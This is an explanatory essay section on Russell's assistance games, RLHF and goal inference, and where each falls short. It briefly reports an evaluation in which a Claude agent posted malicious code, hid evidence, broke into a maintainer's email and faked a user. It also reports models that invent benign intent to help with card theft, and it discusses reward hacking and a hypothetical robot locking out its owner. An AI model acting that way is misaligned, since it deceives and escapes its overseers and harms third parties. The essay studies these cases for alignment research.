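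People who share a machine also have a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, studies a robot that watches several people and then acts for all of them. Suppose Alice and her housemates order their own pizzas for a while, and then the robot serves everyone the most popular kind. Alice values pineapple at 0.6, sausage at 0.4 and plain at 0. None of her housemates likes pineapple, and they are evenly split between sausage and plain.

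If Alice orders pineapple, the robot has to toss a coin between sausage and plain, which is worth 0.2 to her on average. If she orders sausage, she breaks the tie and gets 0.4 each time the robot serves dinner. The totals depend on how long each stage lasts:

| Dinners Alice orders | Dinners the robot serves | Total if she orders pineapple | Total if she orders sausage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
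| 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Misleading the robot is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, where she would have to eat ten pizzas that weren't her favorite. Fickinger and colleagues argue that demonstrations can discourage lying in this way, whereas lying in an ordinary vote has no such drawback.

When the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard applies. If the robot follows a rule without randomness, that rule gives everyone a best strategy, whatever the others do, only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets a single person choose. Fickinger and colleagues also simulated two people teaching a robot on a small grid. One did best by demonstrating honestly when the other had similar preferences, but by giving a misleading demonstration when their preferences were quite different.

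The original assistance game avoids this problem because the human and the robot share the same reward. The same researchers propose letting people take turns controlling the robot, so that lying means giving up something they want now. This reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't determine how much each person's preferences should count.

### Is there a utility function to find?

This section has so far assumed that each person has definite preferences, which a machine might misread. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target. They argue that a utility function leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may not be measurable on a common scale. They propose that machines instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected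 negotiate those standards.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, goes further and argues that a machine can't learn from behavior what people ought to have. When someone picks one of two answers, the recorded choice is the same whether they are acting on a deep ethical commitment or a whim, following the crowd, misunderstanding the question, or trying to influence what the system does later. Spizzirri connects this with David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what anyone ought to do without an added premise about values.

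Russell's first principle supplies such a premise by telling the machine to satisfy human preferences. Hume's argument doesn't refute him, but it shows that the premise needs its own defense. Spizzirri replies that assistance games also assume human values take the form of a utility function, and rejects this assumption by drawing on Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality can conflict without any correct way to weigh them.

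Spizzirri treats Berlin's view as proof that the assumption is false, but it is only an influential position. The machine could also keep several utility functions without weighing them against each other, as Benavoli and colleagues propose. Spizzirri objects that the machine still has to pick an action, and that asking people every time would be impractical. This is a good objection to asking about every decision, but a weaker one to asking only about the few where important values conflict.

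Spizzirri is mainly concerned with specifications that have stopped changing. For example, designers might require an assistant to get consent, and define consent as explicit approval. The assistant might then build so much trust that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. Russell's machine is less exposed to this problem than one with a fixed objective, because it keeps learning about preferences. But if its designers treat every approval as good evidence of what the user wants, more approvals will only make it more confident.

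Even people with definite values may be unable to express them when they don't understand the choice. In his slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer compares asking people about a highly advanced AI's decisions to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but that is little help in choosing a country. Russell defines preferences by imagining people comparing two films of possible lives, which assumes that someone can make films those people would understand.

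### What Russell's replies leave open

Russell accepts many of these difficulties. He writes that researchers can extend assistance games to people who are imperfectly rational, don't know their own preferences or share a machine with others. A machine should also account for the way people organize their actions into goals and subgoals. Someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction and then chooses the words, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words. A machine that accounted for this wouldn't treat a clumsy sentence as evidence that the writer prefers it.

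These replies work best when people make ordinary mistakes. Psychologists can study how chess players overlook traps, and designers can build the findings into the machine. The remaining uncertainty matters less for avoiding disasters than for minor choices. Almost any sensible model of human error implies that people don't want to starve, though such models may differ on whether someone really prefers tea.

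Russell's list of research problems includes whether a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022 or in 2035, and how much Bob's preference for coffee should count against Alice's preference for tea. These problems involve philosophy and the social sciences, and better psychology won't settle them. Until people agree on answers, whoever builds the machine has to choose them.

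## Can assistance games be solved for realistic tasks?

Even when designers have decided whose preferences count and how to weigh them, a robot still has to compute what to do. The cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved in 2018 had only a handful of recipes. In April 2025, researchers at Berkeley trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is the largest assistance game anyone has tackled, but it is set in a world of blocks where the researchers could score every move exactly.

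### Why the computation is hard

Suppose the dinner robot's owner has 30 independent yes-or-no preferences about food. That allows more than a billion (2³⁰) possible objectives, and the robot needs a probability for each. It also has to plan for how those probabilities will change. If the owner can do ten different things at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences over ten steps, and a complete plan needs a response to every one. The robot also has to predict what the owner will do, which may depend on what the owner expects from the robot.

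Researchers therefore kept their games small. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work mostly used small two-dimensional grids, about ten or fewer possible objectives, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on a related game recalls that simulating the human was easy and that the immediate obstacle was finding the best policy for the robot. Malik's method was exponentially faster than the standard one, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider even it too slow for a robot to use while it works.

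### What assistance adds to learning a reward first

An approach that takes less computation has two stages. The robot first learns a reward function from human feedback, then acts on it. Rohin Shah, Russell and others compared this approach with assistance games in a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, so the robot can consider how its actions will affect what it learns and how later learning will affect its actions.

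Suppose the owner is out until six. Curry and soup both take half an hour of chopping onions and then half an hour of cooking. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts will wait until six, ask which dish the owner wants and serve it at seven. A robot in an assistance game can chop the onions first, ask at six and serve dinner at half past six. It has no reason to ask about curry if there is no curry powder in the house. If it sees the owner getting out the rice, it may not need to ask at all.

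Engineers could get some of these benefits by alternating the two stages, so that the robot regularly updates its reward function and replans. But the robot would still treat its latest estimate as final each time it planned. If that estimate slightly favored curry, the robot could start cooking at five and finish the wrong dish as the owner came home.

### An assistant that builds houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and others had a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each location contains air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see the blueprint, and the two can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the person builds. They share a score, which rises by one each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by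 one for each mistake. The houses came from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers tested the assistant on houses it had not seen in training.

The researchers first fixed a model of the person, which turns the game into a single-agent problem. They then trained an assistant with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but the resulting assistant barely helped. If an assistant is 60 percent sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average but loses a point 40 percent of the time. The person's own moves also change the score. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so the clearest signal PPO gets is to build almost nothing.

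Their new algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, a way of simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game. The building assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will score, so its network learns to predict both. It then searches as follows:

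1. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and averages the reward over the goals it considers possible.
4. It continues until it reaches a new situation, estimates how good that is, and updates its estimates for the actions that led there.

The assistant's network gives a probability for each of ten block types, counting air, at each of 1,100 locations. Each action changes at most one block, so these 11,000 numbers are enough to calculate an action's average reward, and the assistant never has to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Few human objectives can be split into parts this easily; the value of a dinner, for example, is not the sum of the values of its ingredients.

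The researchers tested each assistant on 1,000 houses with a simulated person that imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO after tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The researchers tuned PPO partly by rewarding it only for the assistant's own blocks. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself. AssistanceZero did just as well when it used the trained network without search, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game. But it became useless when the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier moves, which suggests that it was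 inferring the design from the person's behavior.

### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant that trains with a simulated person may fail with a real one. The researchers compared eight models of human players. Two simply tried to maximize the score, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann model of noisy choice. Three imitated recordings of five people over 18 sessions, and three combined this imitation with tree search. Here are the main ones, with lower prediction errors meaning a better match to what people did:

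| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-maximizing, with noise (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Score-maximizing (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The score-maximizing models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with these models also did worst when the researchers paired them with other simulated people. The model that used imitation alone predicted actions best but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose imitation with search for their final assistant. The Boltzmann model may be a reasonable starting point for inferring preferences, but it predicted people's next actions poorly in this game.

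### A comparison with the training of language assistants

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The researchers built a Minecraft version of this process. They generated 10,000 sessions with the imitation model and trained a network to predict the builder's next action, without giving it access to the blueprint. The result was similar to a code-completion tool, which acts when it can predict the user's next action with high confidence. They then fine-tuned the network on recordings of an expert human assistant, trying 540 combinations of settings.

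The final simulated person placed or broke 245 blocks when working alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant, and 179 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero had an advantage because it had trained with that same simulated person. The fine-tuned assistant also had only about nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from.

A study with 16 real people is better evidence. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They didn't know which assistant they had. On average, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.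 When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others itself.

This is what Russell's theory predicts, since a correction is evidence about the goal. But the researchers didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. They also didn't compare it with full RLHF, the further training on human judgments that most language assistants receive. They explain that RLHF would be hard to apply here because more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a judge could hardly tell whether a step left was better than a step up.

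AssistanceZero also solves only the assistant's side of the game. It finds a good response to a fixed model of a person, whereas in the original game the person also chooses how to teach the robot. Because the training and test houses came from the same collection, the assistant's prior was about right from the start. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how a machine would behave if its designers had left what people really want out of its prior.

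### Two algorithms with guarantees

Two papers from July 2026 prove stronger results for simpler games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study repeated games and set a target of about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. If that pair would have earned 8,000 points, the target is about 5,057. They call the shortfall from the target "assistance regret", and their algorithms' average regret per round shrinks toward zero as play continues.

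Searching through every pair of strategies would take far too long. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. The researchers avoid this search by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu, in which each human action orders a particular response. The menu is worth as much to the human as the best item on it. If curry is worth 9 and soup 6, adding curry to an empty menu adds 9, but adding it to a menu with soup on it adds only 3. Efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns, and the 63 percent comes from them.

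The human's algorithm uses these methods to plan for both players. The assistant learns separately, by trial and error, which response to each human action earns the most reward. It needs to know only its own actions and the reward after each round.

That last requirement is a large concession. In the original assistance game the robot never observes the reward, and Russell argued in 2017 that a reward signal is only evidence of what people want. A real assistant would have to rely on people's reports of how satisfied they were, which can be wrong. The main guarantees also assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so they don't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants. Each round is a single exchange, and longer tasks with one lasting preference are left to future work.

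*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, finds a kind of game in which the robot can learn the goal from a single human action. Their example is the one with two stacked blocks, where the human wants two more blocks placed, either both at the side or one at the side and one on top. Suppose each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, and the robot initially gives "both at the side" a probability of 20 percent.

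The method starts with a robot that expects no teaching and sometimes makes mistakes, and works out which first move would be best for a human playing with it:

| What the human wants | Expected score after starting at the side | After starting on top |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the side | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| One of each | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants one block on top and one at the side therefore does better by starting on top, so the final robot can take a block at the side to mean "both at the side". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if each goal has its own signal and sending the signal loses nothing. In their calculations for the block game, if the human was rational enough, the robot could become nearly certain of the right shape even when it initially gave that shape a probability of 1 percent.

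They tested the method only by calculation, and real people might not behave as it assumes. Suppose the human ignores the robot and, when they want one of each, starts at the side half the time. At the odds above, the new robot builds the wrong shape in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of games, while a robot that expects no teaching fails in 20 percent. The two researchers reply that their robot responds more to what the human does, which gives the human more control. That control is much more valuable to someone who has learned the signals than to a first-time user.

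The method takes time proportional to the number of goals, so it is fast for two shapes but infeasible for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. It also requires at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft game has roughly 20,000 actions, so if all the houses were equally likely, a person would need more than 90 moves to single one out. In practice, fewer moves can be enough because the assistant has a model of what houses usually look like.

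### Shopping, household tasks and code

In conversation, nobody can list the user's possible goals in advance. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, wrote that researchers had not yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They proposed a version in which the user's goals are expressed in ordinary language and can change. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people and later add "no dairy".

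Ma and colleagues' system asks a language model to suggest sets of goals, discard unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. It treats the sets that win most often as the most likely, and either acts on them or asks another question. The researchers tested it on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each area, at least one version matched or beat systems that used only the conversation or a summary of it, though it was slightly more expensive to run. Language models played the users and did most of the grading, and the researchers don't claim that the system finds the best strategy.

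One of their smaller tests shows that a system can be very good at choosing among possible goals and still fail because it doesn't generate the right one. On 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing goals in pairs always found the right goal when it was on the list of candidates, while simpler methods found it 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the system had to write its own list, its accuracy fell to 33 percent, no better than answering from the question alone.

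Another approach avoids the hardest inference, which is working out the person's goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains agents to increase a person's influence over what happens, and tests them on a grid and in the cooking game Overcooked. But a person with more influence doesn't always get a better result. For example, someone who wants dinner may not want control over every step of making it.

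Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to train language assistants by solving assistance games. Each goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

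No developer appears to have deployed an assistant trained this way. To make it work, researchers would need simulated users who behave like real ones over long conversations, tasks varied enough to cover what people actually want, and a reliable judge. In Minecraft, the program could compare every block with the blueprint, but a language model judging an essay or a medical plan can make mistakes, and training would reward the assistant for exploiting them.

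## What became of the proposal once language models were trained on human feedback?

While researchers were solving assistance games about recipes and blocks, language model developers settled on another way of learning from people, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Developers who use RLHF accept Russell's point that nobody can write down everything people want. But they turn people's judgments into a single score before anyone uses the model, then train the model to maximize that score.

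### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which it had pretrained to predict the next piece of text in internet documents. A pretrained model imitates, so it continues a text without necessarily answering it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows one such model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the name George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. A model with further training gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

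Ouyang and colleagues added this further training in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer.
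3. The model practiced on another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each response, and the PPO algorithm adjusted the language model to get higher scores.

The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). According to the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

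If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The prediction is the same for scores of 12 and 11, because it depends only on the difference. This is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice with two options and β = 1, so RLHF relies on an assumption about human error common in inverse reinforcement learning.

During training, the reward model's loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the response the person chose. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons.

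In the third step, the language model maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model from the first step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π gives. β, which is unrelated to the β of the Boltzmann model, sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those the contractors ranked. Without the penalty, training can lead to odd responses that score well but that nobody would like.

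The method worked well. In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's. They even preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### What RLHF shares with Russell's program, and what it drops

RLHF follows much of Russell's third principle, since everything in the reward model comes from human choices. It also avoids the mistake of asking engineers to write the objective themselves. Lambert describes reward modeling as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, with the same broad aim but methods so different that people often treat the two as separate fields.

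It drops the second principle. Once the reward model is finished, the third step is the standard model again, because the language model optimizes a score that nothing in its training treats as possibly mistaken. The differences from an assistance game are these:

| | Assistance game | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Whose choices count as evidence | The person the machine is helping | Mostly contractors judging other people's requests |
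| What the machine maximizes | Expected reward over many possible objectives | One learned score, minus the penalty for drifting |
| When evidence changes the objective | While the machine acts | Between rounds of training |
| What a question is worth | The improvement it makes to later actions | The score that a response containing a question receives |

A Bradley-Terry probability is a prediction about a choice, not a measure of uncertainty about the objective. Suppose 60 percent of the people who ask for a curry recipe want a quick one and 40 percent want an authentic one. If the comparisons reflect these proportions, the quick recipe's score will be higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model would learn the same difference if everyone slightly preferred quick recipes and often chose carelessly.

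Suppose π_ref gives the two recipes equally often. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| β | How often the trained model gives the quick recipe | How often users get the recipe they want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

With a small penalty, the model nearly always gives the recipe the majority wants and disappoints almost everyone else. With a larger penalty, it mixes the two recipes, which helps even less. If it asked "quick or authentic?", nearly everyone would get the right recipe after a short delay.

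RLHF could in principle teach a model to ask, since a question is one of the responses people can rank. But if a user wants a recipe, a contractor comparing single responses sees only a recipe and a clarifying question, not the better recipe the question would have led to. *AssistanceZero* argues that rewarding highly rated single responses therefore discourages a model from asking or hedging. Ouyang and colleagues probably made this worse by telling contractors to do their best to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Contractors therefore resolved the milder ambiguities themselves, and the worst ones never reached the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor's guess could differ from what the user had intended.

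The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. Reward models trained on one group of contractors predicted 72.4 percent of that group's choices and 69.6 percent of other contractors' choices. Some of the disagreement between contractors is carelessness and some is a real difference in taste, and a single score can't separate the two. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with "human values".

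*AssistanceZero* also argues that assistance games remove a reason to deceive. An RLHF model is rewarded for any response that people rate highly, including a false one they can't check, whereas an assistant in the game gains only if the person's true reward rises. This holds in a simulation where the program knows the true reward. But developers who train on real people's requests have to rely on people's judgments of the result, so the same incentive could return.

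RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. In Tülu 3, a model with a fully published recipe, this stage used about 10,000 prompts and followed training on about a million example responses and a million comparisons. DeepSeek then used this kind of training on a large scale for R1. For these tasks, developers have moved back toward the standard model. A fixed objective suits a mathematics problem with one correct answer, as it suits a route planner, but it suits software less well because a program can pass every test and still do something its user would hate.

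### Putting uncertainty back into the reward

Some researchers have tried to make the reward model represent uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) cites work on several approaches, including ensembles, probabilistic reward models and pessimistic reward models.

An ensemble consists of several reward models that researchers train separately, for instance from different random starting points. Suppose five of them score two responses:

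| | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strange response | 9, 8, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |

Training on the average score favors the strange response. A pessimistic method favors the ordinary one, because it uses the lowest score or subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the scores. The same rule made the cautious robot avoid lava, and it has the same weakness here, since it also rejects good responses that are unusual.

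A probabilistic, or Bayesian, reward model gives each response a range of plausible scores, such as 3 ± 0.5 for one response and 4 ± 3 for another. Training can then take the width of each range into account. A range resembles the prior in an assistance game more closely than a single score does.

Either method can detect an error only when the estimated reward is uncertain. If contractors tend to favor long responses, all five reward models can learn to favor them too, and they will then agree on a bad score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share some errors. Similarly, an agent whose prior excludes the true objective can become confident in a wrong one.

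These methods also leave the uncertainty with the trainer, whereas Russell wanted the AI system itself to be uncertain. The trainer uses the range of scores to compute a more cautious reward, which the language model then learns to maximize. The model may never learn which of its responses the reward models disagreed about, so training gives it no reason to consult the user about them. One proposal sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model for a second opinion. That is a form of asking, but it happens during training, and the stronger model answers instead of the user.

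### Do assistants ask when a request is unclear?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions directly, the models typically answered more than 95 percent of the time. Claude models asked the most clarifying questions, but only for about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

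Su and Cardie blame training that rewards responses people rate as helpful. Their explanation fits the argument about single responses, but they didn't compare models with and without such training. Their prompt also asked for a direct answer, which may explain part of the result.

The models were also worse at recognizing ambiguity than the 60 to 80 percent suggests, because many of them called clear questions ambiguous too. Suppose a model correctly labels 70 percent of the ambiguous questions and 40 percent of the clear ones, which is within the range Su and Cardie found. If it asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would do so for 658 of the 1,000 questions, and 255 of those 658 would be clear. Most users would find that tiresome. For a question about a film, naming the most likely actress or listing all three may well be better than asking.

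The study is therefore good evidence that these models didn't ask for clarification when they judged a request ambiguous, and weaker evidence that they should have. It also tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which covers longer conversations, found that models were much more reliable when a request lacked an explicit piece of information than when they had to infer an unstated intention. This gap is more worrying for Russell's proposal, because people seldom know which of their preferences they have left unstated.

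One way to decide when to ask is to return to the assistance game. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as a game in which θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The shared reward is

R = G(s, θ) − C(a_user, a_agent)

G measures how well the conversation has served the user's intent. C measures what the user loses by reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong kind of help, and users can adjust it. The assistant predicts how the user would reply and asks a question if the expected improvement in G exceeds the expected increase in C. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in their tests, which makes the tests fairer than if it had practiced with that same simulated user.

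Suppose a user tells an assistant to send a draft to Sam, and the address book has two Sams. The assistant is 90 percent sure which one the user means. Sending the draft to the right Sam is worth 1, and asking first lowers that value by 0.2. If the wrong Sam would just ignore the message, a mistake is worth 0, so sending at once is worth 0.9 on average, asking is worth 0.8, and the assistant should send it. If the draft is confidential and a mistake is worth −20, sending at once is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the assistant should ask. The request is equally ambiguous in both cases, so a rule based only on ambiguity would get one of them wrong.

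### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Developers also publish instructions for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include a calculation similar to the one about the two Sams. They tell a model to weigh the expected harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of another exchange on the user. If a request is simple and has a likely interpretation, the model should act on that interpretation and state its assumption. It should ask a clarifying question when a mistake would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous.

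Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment than on calculation. It says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, reading their requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer may waste hours, the constitution suggests that Claude ask its question and keep working, or make choices that are easy to reverse. It calls for special caution before destructive actions.

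In ordinary cases the two documents would lead to similar behavior, and Russell could endorse most of it. They differ from his proposal on why a model should accept correction. The Model Spec tells models not to adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and says this priority shouldn't depend on Claude's uncertainty about its own judgment. In Russell's theory, that uncertainty is the reason to defer. Anthropic's approach is closer to the insurance that Christiano and other critics wanted.

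Both documents describe the behavior developers want, but training has to produce it. A developer can write "ask if a mistake would be costly" and then reward responses that don't ask.

### Does inferring intent make a model an uncertain assistant?

Language models arguably already do much of what Russell proposed. To predict text well, a model has to learn how different people write and what they tend to want, which is the broad prior that Russell hoped machines would get from books. A conversation then narrows that prior. If a user asking for a cake recipe adds that one guest can't eat dairy, the model gives a different recipe without being retrained. It is using information about the user's preferences at run time, even if it has no explicit list of objectives with probabilities attached.

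On this reading, the King Midas problem looks less serious than it did in 2014. A person who tells a current assistant to "make dinner as cheaply as possible" doesn't expect it to suggest stealing the ingredients. The assistant fills in what the instruction left out, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped machines would do with incomplete contracts. This is real progress on the problem that Russell's early examples illustrated.

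However, as Russell replied to Brooks, a machine can understand what people want without being motivated by it. Evidence from language models now supports this. Conitzer cites experiments by Yong and Bach on models that had received harmless extra training in mathematics or code. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details, such a model might reason that the user was probably a security professional testing a defense, although nothing in the request suggested this, and then help. These models inferred an intention from context, but they chose one that let them proceed.

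A second case involves an agent that knew people objected. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. While trying to complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainers got in its way, it hid evidence, broke into a maintainer's email and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. An assistant that treated objections as evidence about its objective would have stopped. One incident doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but this one is hard to explain as a failure to understand what the maintainers wanted.

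The favorable reading describes ordinary requests fairly well, where giving people what they meant is the easiest way to get a high rating. It gives little reassurance about cases where something else would earn a high rating more easily. Even great skill at guessing people's intentions doesn't show that a model has the objective the off-switch theorem requires.

### Goals that nobody chose

The opposite reading is that Russell's argument is out of date because designers no longer choose a machine's objective. In deep learning, an engineer chooses only a training reward, and training adjusts the network's billions of numbers until its behavior earns that reward. Many different goals could produce that behavior, and the engineer doesn't choose among them.

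*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from Russell's center at Berkeley, CHAI, studies one form of this problem. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a proxy goal that coincides with the true one in training but not afterwards. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far end of the level. When researchers move the coin, the trained agent often runs past it to the end. The designers had specified the right reward, so a better specification wouldn't have helped.

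The same thing could happen with the kind of objective Russell recommends. Suppose engineers train the dinner robot in an assistance game and reward it for satisfying its owner. In training, it does well by stopping whenever the owner objects. It might learn to care about what the owner wants or to avoid hearing objections. Both goals earn full reward in training, but in a house where the robot can lock the kitchen door, a robot with the second goal might do so to avoid hearing the owner object.

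The researchers at Berkeley tested whether an agent could avoid such errors by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. CHAI reports that it mostly can, though current methods have substantial weaknesses. Help consistently improved the agent's results in CoinRun, but with methods that relied on its internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the agent didn't represent the coin internally at all, so it wasn't uncertain whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level.

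This result makes the objection more precise. Uncertainty about objectives is useful only if training produces it, and ordinary training does not push a network to track distinctions that never affect its reward. Engineers could vary the coin's position so that the distinction matters, but they would have to think of that variation first, just as they would have to think of a feature to include it in a prior.

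Developers say openly that they lack this kind of control. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes of "intellect we don't fully understand" and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the much darker conclusion that training will give machines motives unlike ours and that such machines would be fatal. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that AI systems with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On this view, developers don't have to reproduce human values, or even know exactly what a model's goals are, but they still face the demanding task of getting its behavior right in dangerous situations that they can't safely rehearse.

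The objection is right that choosing a better objective is no longer enough, but it goes too far if it implies that the choice doesn't matter. Training on a reward shapes what a network does even when it doesn't determine the network's goals, and a bad reward pushes its behavior in the wrong direction. An engineer who trains a model to get high ratings, and succeeds perfectly, still has a model that seeks high ratings. Developers now face both the problem Russell described and the problem of getting any chosen objective into the network.

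Conitzer asks whether researchers move too easily between theories of an abstract superintelligence and today's language models. The caution applies to both readings. A chatbot's politeness doesn't prove that a far more capable agent would accept correction, nor does the behavior of an agent in a video game show what a model with broad knowledge of people would learn.

### Russell's responses

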